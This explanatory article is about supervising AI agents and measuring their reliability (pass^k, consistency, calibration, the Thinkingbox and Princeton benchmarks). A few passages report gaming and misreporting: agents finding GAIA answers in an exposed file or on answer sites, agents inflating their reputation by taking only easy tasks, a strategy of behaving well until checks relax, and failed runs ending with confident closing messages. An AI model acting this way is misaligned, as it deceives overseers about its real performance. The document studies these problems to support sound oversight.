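# When AI agents can be trusted with unsupervised work, and how to tell

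## What it means to hand work to an AI agent unsupervised

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop to work towards a goal. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, which takes in text and produces text or code. Given a job, the agent checks the current situation, chooses an action such as searching a database or sending an email, and reads the result. It repeats this until the job is done or control returns to a person. Companies use agents for work such as writing software and answering customers, and they have to decide how closely to supervise them. Work is unsupervised when its results take effect without a person checking each one first. An agent that has completed a task many times may still be unsuited to unsupervised work, because whoever stops checking bears the consequences of every failure that a check would have caught.

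Researchers have no standard definition of an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes definitions from two leading developers. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes them as systems in which language models direct their own processes and tool use. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* excludes simple chatbots and divides an agent into a model, the tools it can call and the instructions it runs under.

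An agent's freedom to choose its own steps is what matters for supervision, because nobody can list beforehand everything it might do. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) conclude from this in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people have to assess an agent's actions while it runs, since testing before release cannot cover every case. Taken strictly, that would rule out unsupervised work. But employers can't list everything a new employee might do either, and they still stop checking most employees' work at some point. The question is when it is reasonable to stop checking an agent's work.

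### One refund, four arrangements

OpenAI's guide gives refund approval as an example of work that suits an agent, because it involves exceptions and judgement that fixed rules handle badly. Suppose a customer writes that their headphones arrived broken and asks for $80 back. The agent reads the message, looks up the order, compares the purchase date with the shop's refund policy and perhaps asks for a photograph. So far it has only gathered information, but next it either refuses the refund or calls the tool that sends the money. The shop can arrange supervision around that last step in at least four ways.

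The agent can only recommend a decision and give its reasons. A clerk reads the recommendation, decides, and makes the payment. The agent has no access to the payment tool, so a bad recommendation wastes only a little of the clerk's time, provided the clerk notices that it is bad.

Alternatively, a person approves each action. The agent fills in the payment itself and pauses, and the clerk sees the amount, order number and stated reason, then presses a button to approve it. This saves the clerk from looking up the order and typing in the payment, but every customer still waits for a human. The clerk may also see less than before, so if the agent has pulled up the wrong order, the refund will still look sensible on the approval screen.

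Under sampling, the agent pays refunds immediately and a supervisor checks some of them afterwards. Suppose it pays 1,000 refunds a day, 20 of them wrongly, and the supervisor checks 50 at random the next morning. On average, the sample will include one of the wrong refunds and miss the other 19. Sampling therefore does little to stop individual errors, but it gives the shop an estimate of how often the agent errs and some chance of spotting a pattern.

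Finally, the shop may have nobody check the agent's work. It then learns of mistakes only from complaints or its accounts, if at all. Complaints will mostly reveal wrongful refusals, because most customers whom the agent wrongly pays won't report it.

Work becomes unsupervised once people check only a sample of the agent's refunds, because refunds then take effect before anyone has looked at them. Engineers have used graded scales like this for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea vehicles. For agents, it adopts the five levels that Feng and colleagues proposed in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which are named for the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Feng's approver does less than a clerk who approves every refund,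 because the agent asks only when it gets stuck or reaches a risky step. The observer can read activity logs but can step in only with an emergency off switch.

Most real arrangements probably mix these. A shop might let the agent make payments under $50 and hold the rest for a clerk. OpenAI's guide recommends rating each tool by factors such as reversibility and financial impact, and it lists large refunds among the actions that should trigger human oversight "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes the same idea as graduated autonomy, in which deployers relax approval requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability.

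Calling an arrangement supervised can mislead, though. Mitchell and colleagues point out that having an overseer does not guarantee oversight. People who face one approval prompt after another stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue. A shop whose clerks do this believes that a person is checking each refund, when in practice almost no checking takes place. Its records are also misleading, because a 99.8% approval rate could mean either that the agent is nearly always right or that the clerks have stopped reading.

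### Capability and reliability

An agent's capability is what it can do, while its reliability is whether it does it every time and whether its failures stay within bounds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines reliability more loosely, as the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intended. That definition is reasonable, but it obscures a distinction that matters a lot to someone about to stop checking the agent's work.

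Suppose two refund agents each handle 98 cases in 100 correctly. The first fails only on orders that shipped in several parcels, where it underpays by a few dollars. The second can fail on any kind of order, and it occasionally pays ten times the amount due. The shop could leave the first agent unsupervised by sending split shipments to a clerk. It cannot do the same with the second, because it cannot tell which cases to hold back or how large the next mistake will be. In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say roughly that accuracy concerns how often an agent fails and reliability concerns how it fails. A principal, the person or organisation the agent works for, needs to know both.

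The systems around an agent can limit the harm from its mistakes. If the payment tool blocks any refund larger than the price of the order, the agent cannot overpay a customer tenfold. *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2000) argues more generally that delegating requires less trust in the other party when the environment is safer.

How much reliability a job needs also depends on whether a person reviews the agent's output. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish augmentation, where an agent helps a person who reviews the output, from automation, where the output takes effect directly. Augmentation requires less reliability, which they call a "discount". An agent can be useful for suggestions but unfit to send money by itself, so a company can value its agents and still have reason to keep its clerks.

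### Narrow and broad delegation

Narrow delegation hands over one well-defined kind of task, such as refunds under $100 for goods that arrived damaged. Broad delegation hands over a whole role or an open-ended mix of tasks, such as "run customer service". *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for how people and agents should delegate work to one another, makes a related distinction between atomic execution and open-ended delegation. In atomic execution, an agent follows a strict specification for a narrow task. In open-ended delegation, it has the authority to break an objective into parts and pursue its own sub-goals.

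An agent can have a fairly broad mix of tasks and almost no discretion, as when it handles refunds, address changes and delivery questions under tight rules for each. Usually, however, a broader role brings more discretion, because nobody can write tight rules for everything that may come up. Castelfranchi and Falcone list excessively open delegation, which lets the other party make choices and plans it is unable to make well, among the harms of overconfidence. Breadth also weakens the evidence about how well an agent will perform. A shop can count how many damaged-goods refunds its agent got right, since the cases are similar, but that count does little to predict how the agent would deal with a journalist's enquiry or a threat to sue.

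### The trust threshold

The trust threshold is the reliability at which a particular principal would rationally stop checking an agent on particular work. The game theory paper *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines trust as reduced monitoring. In its model, players meet repeatedly, and checking whether a partner cooperated lowers a player's payoff. A trusting player starts by checking every round and keeps a tally of cooperative moves minus defections. Once the tally passes a set threshold, the player checks only occasionally, at random. If one of these checks reveals a defection, the player goes back to checking every round for the rest of the game.

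A shop might do much the same with refunds, moving from approving each one to checking a sample, and back again after a bad sample. The model also includes a strategy that exploits such players by cooperating until they relax and then defecting. So a good record earned under observation supports trust only if behaviour stays the same when there is less observation. The modellers choose the threshold in the game, whereas a principal needs some basis for setting one.

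People leave AI agents unsupervised largely because checking their work takes time and effort. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that oversight can undermine an agent's core value, which is its ability to operate autonomously. In the model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a worker who keeps a task has to do it, while a worker who delegates has to pay for the AI, verify its output, and redo the task whenever verification finds an error. A glance catches only the obvious mistakes, and finding the rest requires recomputing the answer or asking an expert. For a refund, a glance means reading the amount, but a thorough check means reopening the order history, by which time the clerk has more or less done the job. The worker has to weigh this effort against the losses from errors that nobody catches.

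Tomašev and colleagues supply the distinction that explains why these thresholds differ. Reputation, in their terms, is the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability. Trust is a private threshold that each delegator sets and that depends on context. An agent can have an excellent reputation and still fall short of what someone requires for a high-stakes task. (The same authors also define trust as a degree of belief in the agent, which is not quite the same thing as a threshold. Castelfranchi and Falcone offer a way to tidy this up. Trust comes in degrees, they argue, but the decision to delegate is yes or no, so there has to be a point at which the degree suffices.)

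Suppose an agent's public record shows one wrong refund in 200, and suppose a wrong refund loses the full amount. A seller of phone cases whose average refund is $15 loses an average of 7.5 cents per refund by not checking, which is less than it would cost to have a clerk check. A jeweller whose average refund is $4,000 loses an average of $20 per refund, which is more than a few minutes of a clerk's time costs. So the jeweller can reasonably pay for checks while the phone case seller goes without them, even though both have read the same record.

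A single principal's threshold also varies from task to task. Tomašev and colleagues list task characteristics that affect delegation, including how much harm a failure does, how easily anyone can verify the result and whether the effects can be undone. The phone-case seller might let the agent issue refunds unchecked but still check every account deletion. It might also lower its threshold for refunds, without changing the agent, by paying them in store credit, which it can cancel. Tomašev and colleagues would give agents standing permissions for low-stakes, reversible work. In fields such as healthcare, they would grant access only for the task at hand and require human approval where appropriate. They borrow here from contingency theory, a school of management research which holds that no organisational structure is best everywhere.

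For some work, no chance of success may be high enough to justify delegation. Castelfranchi and Falcone allow for an "acceptable damage" limit, where a person refuses to delegate work that could cause more damage than that, however small the chance of failure. They also note that too much caution wastes time on needless controls and misses good opportunities, so a high threshold for delegating is not necessarily prudent.

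Tomašev and colleagues observe that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. A principal therefore needs to know which tasks the agent's record covers as well as how they turned out. Nobody can say whether agents are reliable enough without specifying the work, the likely losses and who will bear them. Agents will become reliable enough for some kinds of task while remaining far from it on others.

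### Will reliability follow capability?

People who accept all of this still disagree about how agents will develop. Rabanser and colleagues, whose Princeton study measures several aspects of reliability separately from accuracy, think that reliability lags behind capability and will remain a barrier to deployment unless developers treat it as a separate problem. They expect each tenfold cut in failures to be about as hard as the one before. They concede that they could be wrong, because accuracy might rise so high that the nature of the remaining failures stops mattering, or because reliability might still improve quickly, even if more slowly than accuracy.

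Reliability may instead follow capability on the same trend, with a delay. The evaluation organisation METR tracks the length of task that agents can complete, and *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates that this length grows about as quickly at a stricter success rate of 80%. If that is right, the long jobs that agents manage only sometimes today should eventually become dependable, and a principal who believes this can wait for better models. But that rate still allows one failure in five, so a shop that wants to stop checking its refunds needs the trend to hold at much higher success rates.

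## Success on repeated runs of the same task

An agent that succeeds 80% of the time might fail on the same fifth of its tasks every time, or it might fail now and then on all of them. Its average success rate is the same either way. To tell the difference, researchers run each task several times, because a language model picks its words partly at random and can take different steps on identical requests. They summarise the results with three measures. If p is the agent's chance of success on a particular task, then:

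- pass@1 is the average of p over all tasks, which is the ordinary success rate for a single attempt.
- pass@k is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.
- pass^k (read as "pass hat k") is the average of p^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed.

The formulas assume that attempts are independent. As k grows, pass@k rises towards the share of tasks the agent can solve at all, while pass^k falls towards the share it never fails.

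Pass@k came from code generation, where automatic tests can pick a working program out of k tries. A customer service agent usually gets only one try with each customer, so *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed measuring consistency with pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. The benchmark had 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. A language model played the customer, and the agent used tools to read and change a database while following a written company policy. A run succeeded only if the final database matched the one correct outcome and the agent had told the customer everything they needed to know. GPT-4o, the best model at the time, solved 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

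GPT-4o is long out of date, and so is the original benchmark. *SEATauBench* (2026) uses corrected versions of both task sets and lists later additions covering telecoms, banking and voice calls. But the old result still shows that GPT-4o must have been very reliable on some tasks and poor on others, which the drop from 61% to 25% tends to hide. If it had had a 61% chance of success on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%.

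### Estimating pass^k

Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers have to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. Suppose an agent succeeds in c of n runs on a task. Yao and colleagues count the ways of choosing k runs that all succeeded and divide by the ways of choosing any k runs:

estimated pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The result is then averaged over all tasks. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs. There is one way to choose eight runs from the eight successes and 45 ways to choose eight from all ten runs, so the estimated pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%.

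The formula is unbiased, even though that estimate is lower than 0.8^8, which is 16.8%. With nine successes the estimate would be 20%, and with ten it would be 100%. If the true chance of success is 80%, these estimates average out at exactly 16.8% over many repetitions of the test. The estimate for any single task is still very noisy.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that computing (c/n)^k directly overestimates pass^k on average, because it can count the same successful run more than once, as if it were a fresh attempt. For an agent with a true success rate of 80%, this shortcut applied to ten runs gives an average pass^8 of about 29%, compared with a true value of about 17%.

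Averaging success rates across tasks before raising the result to the power k can understate pass^k. If an agent always solves one task and never solves another, its pass^2 is 50%, but squaring its average success rate gives 25%.

### Two agents with the same average

Suppose a shop receives 100 kinds of request in equal numbers and tests two agents, both with a pass@1 of 80%. The steady agent handles 80 kinds correctly every time and gets the other 20 wrong every time. The erratic agent has an 80% chance of handling each request correctly, whatever its kind. The steady agent's pass^8 and pass^20 are both 80%. The erratic agent's pass^8 is 16.8%, and its pass^20 is 1.2%.

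Even so, if the shop leaves either agent alone with all its customers, about 20 outcomes per hundred will be wrong. If eight customers in a row bring requests of random kinds, both agents have the same 16.8% chance of satisfying all of them. A high pass^k relative to pass@1 means that an agent's mistakes are concentrated in particular kinds of request, which the shop may be able to identify, not that the agent makes fewer mistakes overall.

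This makes the steady agent much easier to delegate to, like the refund agent that failed only on split shipments. The shop can use a few trial runs of each kind of request to find the 20 kinds it should send to a clerk. The erratic agent will still get a fifth of the remaining requests wrong, whichever 20 kinds the shop holds back. Its pass@8 is nearly 100%, so it would do better if the shop could run it several times on each request and keep a correct result. But a person or a program would then have to identify the correct result, which is the checking the shop hoped to avoid.

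The steady agent's advantage depends on whether the shop can recognize the bad kinds of request when they come in. If they differ from the others only in some hard-to-find detail in the order history, the clerk may have to do most of the work just to sort them.

### Thinkingbox

Real agents fall between these extremes, and models with similar averages can fall at quite different points between them. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 507 business workflows, running every task 20 times with each model. The team, from Microsoft and four universities, released the benchmark as Thinkingbox in August 2026. Its tasks cover online retail, hotel bookings, car insurance, IT support at a digital bank, and IT and HR support at a consultancy. The researchers based the tasks on confidential company cases but invented all the records.

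In each run the agent talks to a simulated customer or employee, who may hold back a necessary fact until the agent asks for it. The agent has to follow the company's policy and use its tools to make the right changes. Afterwards a program compares the database with the expected final state. The agent can take any route to that state, but it fails if it enters a wrong value, misses a change or makes an extra one, such as a duplicate ticket. For 30 of the tasks, a language model also checks the agent's final message, for example to make sure it doesn't disclose confidential information about a hotel.

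| Model | pass@1 | pass^20 | pass@20 | Tasks solved in all 20 runs | Tasks solved in some runs | Tasks never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 47.53% | 79.09% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 30.62% | 91.12% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 46.89% | 71.01% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 17.60% | 93.89% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

Claude Opus 5's pass^20 was 47.53%. It would have been about 0.03% if the model had had a 66.5% chance of success on every task. Its failures were heavily concentrated, and the 106 tasks it never solved account for about 62% of its failed runs. Kimi-K3 solved at least 75 of those tasks at least once, so most of them were possible. Opus 5 probably makes the same mistake on many of them each time.

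GPT-6 Astra is close to the steady agent in the shop example, and Kimi-K3 is close to the erratic one. Their average success rates differ by less than one percentage point, but about 70% of Astra's failed runs come from tasks it never solved, compared with 14% of Kimi-K3's. Kimi-K3 therefore scores much higher on pass@20. But Astra has more than three times as many tasks that it solved every time, so it is the better choice for someone who wants to stop checking certain tasks.

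Li and colleagues use the shortcut formula for pass^20 because the unbiased one gives zero to any task with fewer than 20 successes. Kimi-K3 solved only 13.4% of tasks in all 20 runs, so the shortcut makes it look more reliable than it was. Under this stricter count, Astra's figure falls only slightly, to 45.6%, and Opus 5's published figure doesn't change, so the contrast between the models is sharper.

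Some of the variation between runs comes from the simulated customer, whose wording changes each time. Pass^20 on Thinkingbox therefore measures how well an agent handles 20 different conversations about the same problem, which is closer to what a company needs to know than how well it handles 20 exact repeats. However, the simulated customers are easier than real ones because they stay cooperative, never change their minds and don't misremember details.

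### Why failed runs look finished

A company can sort tasks into safe and unsafe only if it notices the failures. In one Thinkingbox run, an employee with read-only access to an internal admin panel asked for permission to make changes. The company's policy required the agent to treat this as a new access request. The agent instead called the tool for granting access, got an error because the employee already had access, and never recovered.

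In about 80% of failures, on average across 14 models, the agent did not recover from a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful search. Sometimes it carried on as if the action had worked.

Li and colleagues then examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 models to see how many would have looked complete to someone who did not inspect the database. In 85% of them, the agent ended with a normal closing message and no outstanding question. In 81%, it had also used a tool that changes records. In 67%, it had done both and the last tool response contained no explicit error. The database comparison showed wrong values in 78% of the failed runs and unintended extra changes in 43%.

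A supervisor who reads closing messages would therefore let most of these failures through. Checking that the agent took some action wouldn't help much, because it usually took one. The supervisor has to compare the records with what they should be. For 477 of its 507 tasks, even Thinkingbox doesn't check what the agent tells the customer, so an agent could make the right change, describe it wrongly and still pass.

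### Where the failures fall

METR found a similar split in software work. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how a GPT-5 agent did on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, around the length at which METR predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. METR runs each task six times. The agent always solved about a third of the tasks, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With an even chance on every task, it would have solved only about 1.6% of them in all six runs.

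However, six runs is a small sample. An agent with a 90% chance of solving a task will pass all six more than half the time, so the tasks that GPT-5 "always" solved probably include some that it would occasionally fail.

Newer models show the same kind of gap on financial work. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 45 audit tasks, with eight runs per task. In each task, the agent had to examine a synthetic company's documents and complete a spreadsheet recording the audit evidence and conclusions. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 69.17% of individual runs but passed all eight runs on only 44.44% of tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 had a larger gap, with 65.83% and 31.11% on the same measures.

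Models also differ in how quickly pass^k falls as k increases. Opus 5.5 drops from 69% on one run to 50% over four, but only to 44% over eight, which suggests that it nearly always solves some of the tasks. Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash start almost level, at 29% and 28%, but by eight runs Kimi K3 has fallen to zero while Gemini has levelled off at 18%. A company could perhaps find a narrow use for Gemini here, but Kimi K3 did not complete any task dependably. *SEATauBench* measures this decline by dividing pass^k by pass@1, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), by Rabanser and colleagues, includes a score for outcome consistency.

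The audit results also suggest that companies can recognise at least some of the difficult tasks in advance. Averaged over all 11 models, agents passed 94.5% of attempts at checking that a set of journal entries was complete, but only 7.6% at auditing revenue and 4.2% at auditing accounts receivable. An audit firm knows which of these tasks it is assigning before the agent starts. Huang and colleagues conclude that agents shouldn't do audit work without professional oversight. That seems right for audit tasks as a whole, but the case for oversight is much weaker for journal-entry checks than for revenue audits. Even the 94.5% pass rate somewhat overstates reliability, because the grading covers an average of only ten selected checks per spreadsheet.

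These scores also depend on how much computation an agent is allowed to use. Most of the audit runs used a medium setting. When Huang and colleagues raised GPT-6 Astra's setting from medium to maximum, its pass@1 rose from 43.6% to 71.1% and the average cost of a run from about $3 to $8.

In *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026), agents with similar average scores again differed in how consistently they solved the same task. The benchmark has 25 simulated banking assignments that agents complete without further instructions from the user. Over eight attempts at each assignment, Gemini 4 Argon averaged 38.5% and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 42%. Opus solved six of the assignments on every attempt, but there were none that Gemini solved every time. With only 25 assignments, the exact numbers could easily shift.

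Some agents repeated the same error across runs when asked to divide $40,000 among three partners. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol got the division right in all eight attempts, but Gemini got it wrong in all eight and Grok 4.7 in seven. All 15 failures produced the same incorrect payments, apparently because the agents had left out a $275 receivable. The total was correct every time, so checking it would not have revealed the error. But a bank that had caught the error once would know what to look for in later runs.

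A pass^k of zero does not by itself show that an agent's failures are repeatable, because an agent that succeeds on one or two of three attempts at every task also has a pass^3 of zero. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) reports a pass^3 of zero for 11 of 13 agents on one class of analytical tasks. One of those agents, GLM-5.3-Flash, also had a pass@3 of zero, so it failed every attempt. Pass@k alone can mislead too. On tasks with an ambiguous constraint, *AM-Bench* (2026) found two models with the same pass@3 of 49.0% but pass^3 scores of 25.5% and 31.3%.

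Training can make an agent more consistent without enabling it to solve many new tasks. Li and colleagues trained the model Qwen3.8-27B on separate workflows of the same type, rewarding it when it reached the correct final state. Its pass@1 on Thinkingbox rose from 51.7% to 60.8%. Milletarì and Kundu compared the model before and after training and found that pass^k rose while pass@20 barely changed. Most of the gain came from tasks the model could already solve sometimes.

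The trained model had a higher success rate on 69 of the 104 digital bank tasks and a lower one on 28. Many of these changes are small enough to be noise, but a better average doesn't guarantee improvement on every task. A company that has stopped checking an agent's work on certain tasks should retest those tasks before switching to a new version of the model.

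## Consistency, robustness, predictability and severity as separate measures

Running a task several times shows whether an agent gets the same result each time. A company about to stop checking an agent's work also needs to know how the agent performs when a customer words a request differently, whether it can tell when it has failed, and how much damage its failures do. A Princeton team measured each of these separately from the success rate in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026).

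The team looked at how engineers in aviation, nuclear power, car-making and similar industries judge the systems they build, and found four recurring concerns: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. It divided these into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). "Safety" here means only how often an agent breaks its operating rules and how serious the violations are. The study doesn't cover deliberate attacks on agents.

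### How the scores work

Four of the metrics concern consistency. Outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs on a task that succeeded. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. Over five runs, four successes give 0.36 and three give only 0.04. The steady agent in the earlier shop example would score 1. The erratic agent would average about 0.49 over five runs per task and 0.36 over a very large number, because small samples exaggerate how consistent an agent is.

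The other three consistency metrics measure how much the agent's process varies between runs, in the mix of actions it takes, their order, and the time and money it uses. A company that audits its agents' steps or has a fixed budget may care about this variation even when the outcomes are all correct.

Robustness is a ratio, capped at 1:

robustness = success rate under changed conditions / normal success rate

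An agent whose success rate drops from 80% to 60% scores 0.75. The team calculated this ratio separately for tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions. Since the ratio compares average success rates, an agent can score 1 even if it fails on different tasks after the change.

For predictability, the team asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task. Calibration measures whether these ratings match the agent's success rate. The calculation sorts the results into groups by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its success rate:

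calibration score = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) × |success rate in group b − average confidence in group b|

Here n_b is the number of results in group b and N is the total. The sum is the calibration error. If an agent reports 90% confidence in a group of results but only 55% of them are correct, that group's error is 0.35.

Discrimination measures whether an agent's confidence is higher when it succeeds than when it fails. If every success is paired with every failure, discrimination is the share of pairs in which the success has the higher confidence, so random ratings would score about 0.5. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings can't help a clerk decide which results to check.

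The Brier score combines the two:

Brier score = 1 − average of (c − y)²

where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. (The usual Brier score leaves out the "1 −", so lower is better.) The agent that always reports 70% scores 0.79. If it instead reported 95% after every success and 30% after every failure, it would score 0.97. The team uses the Brier score as its overall measure of predictability.

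For safety, a language model reads the record of each task and looks for violations, such as refunding too much or skipping an identity check. Compliance is the share of tasks without a violation. The worst violation in a task gets a severity weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and the safety score combines frequency with severity:

safety score = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

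An agent that commits a violation of the highest severity on 1% of tasks still scores 0.99 on safety. Because averages can hide such rare disasters, the team leaves safety out of its overall reliability score, which is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability.

### How the team tested the models

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) to Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026), so the results don't cover GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. One benchmark was GAIA, 165 questions that people usually answer correctly but that require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code. The other was the airline part of τ-bench, cut from 50 tasks to 26 because other researchers had found errors in 24 of them.

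Such errors distort predictability scores as well as success rates. If the benchmark marks a correct result as wrong, an agent that was rightly confident looks overconfident. Gemini 2.5 Pro's predictability score was 0.56 on the original airline tasks and 0.78 on the verified ones, according to Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google.

Each model attempted every task five times. Where possible, the team turned off the deliberate randomness in how a model picks its words, so the agents may look more consistent than they would in ordinary use. GPT-4o wrote five new versions of each request in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. In other tests, the team injected tool faults such as timeouts and server errors, renamed data fields and changed date formats.

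The team also had to stop agents from looking up the answers to GAIA. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the answers were in a file that agents could open, some folder names revealed the benchmark, and agents often went straight to websites that hosted the answers. The current scores come from a version of the test that prevents all three.

### What improved and what did not

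The tracker gives scores averaged over both benchmarks. Google's models allow two comparisons between an older model and a newer one.

| Measure | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 52.8% | 80.0% | 62.2% | 79.1% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Consistency in order of actions | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
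| Robustness to tool faults | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Calibration | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Discrimination | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Compliance | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Overall reliability | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

Outcome consistency rose by 0.12 in each of the two Google comparisons, while the order of actions became slightly less consistent. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that consistency has improved little, which is true only of the order of actions. Across all 15 agents, outcome consistency now ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. The team originally reported a range of 30% to 75%, but corrected its formula after readers pointed out that it gave zero to any task on which the runs disagreed at all.

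Some of the rise in outcome consistency follows automatically from higher success rates. An agent that succeeds half the time overall can score anything from 0 to 1, but one that succeeds 80% of the time cannot score below 0.36. The rise therefore doesn't show that the newer models have become more consistent in any way beyond succeeding more often. Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

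On robustness, most models score close to 1 for tool faults and changed formats, but their scores for rewording vary much more. The team finds it counterintuitive that agents can handle technical failures but have trouble with rewording. However, the fault test may have been too easy. It injects a fault into 20% of tool calls, but in the published pseudocode the testing software then retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on the first, second and third tries, so only about 2% of calls would reach the agent as errors.

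The format changes were also fairly mild. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) tested two agents with larger changes on three other benchmarks, which cover coding, data work and calling software functions. When the instructions were reworded, pass or fail results stayed fairly consistent, at 0.75 to 0.90 on the paper's scale. Changes to the task's surroundings did more harm. One agent, which ran the Kimi-K2 model, fell to a 25% success rate on coding tasks when it had to fetch the problem description from an issue tracker. When the function-calling test switched from JSON to XML, the same agent succeeded only 0.1% of the time, because it kept writing malformed XML. Whether rewording does more harm than changing the surroundings seems to depend on how much the surroundings change, so a company should test the changes it expects to make to its own systems.

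Calibration has clearly improved, most of all in recent Claude models, although every agent was still overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination has not improved consistently. It fell in both Google comparisons, and the team sees no general improvement on GAIA. It did rise on τ-bench, from 0.57 in Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* results to 0.72 in its *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* results. A shop may therefore know quite accurately that its agent gets 80% of refunds right and still have little idea which ones to send to a clerk.

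The overall predictability score partly hides this problem, because the Brier score rises with the success rate. An agent that always reports 100% confidence gets a Brier score equal to its success rate. Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded 79.2% of the time on GAIA and scored 0.80 for predictability. It would have scored higher, at 0.84, if it had reported 79% confidence every time.

Newer models also break fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench is a wrong charge or refund, which is the mistake a shop with an unsupervised refund agent would worry about. The team describes most violations as low to moderate in severity, yet the average severity is 0.5 or higher for ten of the 15 agents on the tracker. The scale is also lenient. The judge, GPT-4o, rates severity from 0 to 10 and is instructed to treat 6 to 8 as "high", with exposure of personal data as an example, but the team's formula counts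 such violations as medium. GPT-4o is also older than most of the models it judged.

### Does reliability lag behind capability?

The study's main claim is that 24 months of rapid gains in success rates brought only small gains in reliability. Success rates on the tracker range from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. But reliability had less room to improve, since even the worst agent scores 0.69. It seems fairer to compare the share of the remaining shortfall that each newer model removed.

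From Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash, the failure rate fell by 58% and the shortfall in reliability fell by 44%. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro, they fell by 45% and 21%, and from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 on τ-bench, by 48% and 41%. Reliability improved less than the success rate in all three cases, though the difference was small for the GPT models. Part of each gain in reliability comes from the Brier score rising with the success rate. The lag looks more serious on GAIA, where Princeton University found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

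A high reliability score doesn't mean that an agent is useful. The least successful agent on the tracker, with a 16.7% success rate, has the fifth-highest outcome consistency, because an agent that fails a task every time is scored as perfectly consistent on it. The team also found that its software had made agents fail every GAIA task involving an Excel file, which would have counted as perfect consistency. Rabanser and colleagues recommend reporting reliability alongside the success rate, which deals with most of this problem.

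The overall score also depends on how the team weighted its parts. Outcome consistency makes up one ninth of it, and compliance does not count towards it. Gemini 3.5 Flash ranks third overall even though its discrimination, at 0.54, is the joint lowest of the 15. An outside reviewer on PREreview objected that equal weights give companies no guidance on what matters for their own use, and that related metrics may count the same strength twice. The team accepts that other weights may suit other uses and advises looking at the individual metrics. It also chose the metrics before running the experiments so that it could not pick ones that favoured its hypothesis. That is a good safeguard against bias, but the overall score is still of little use to a shop. Discrimination is more useful to a shop that plans to send doubtful refunds to a clerk, while compliance and severity matter more if there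 will be no clerk.

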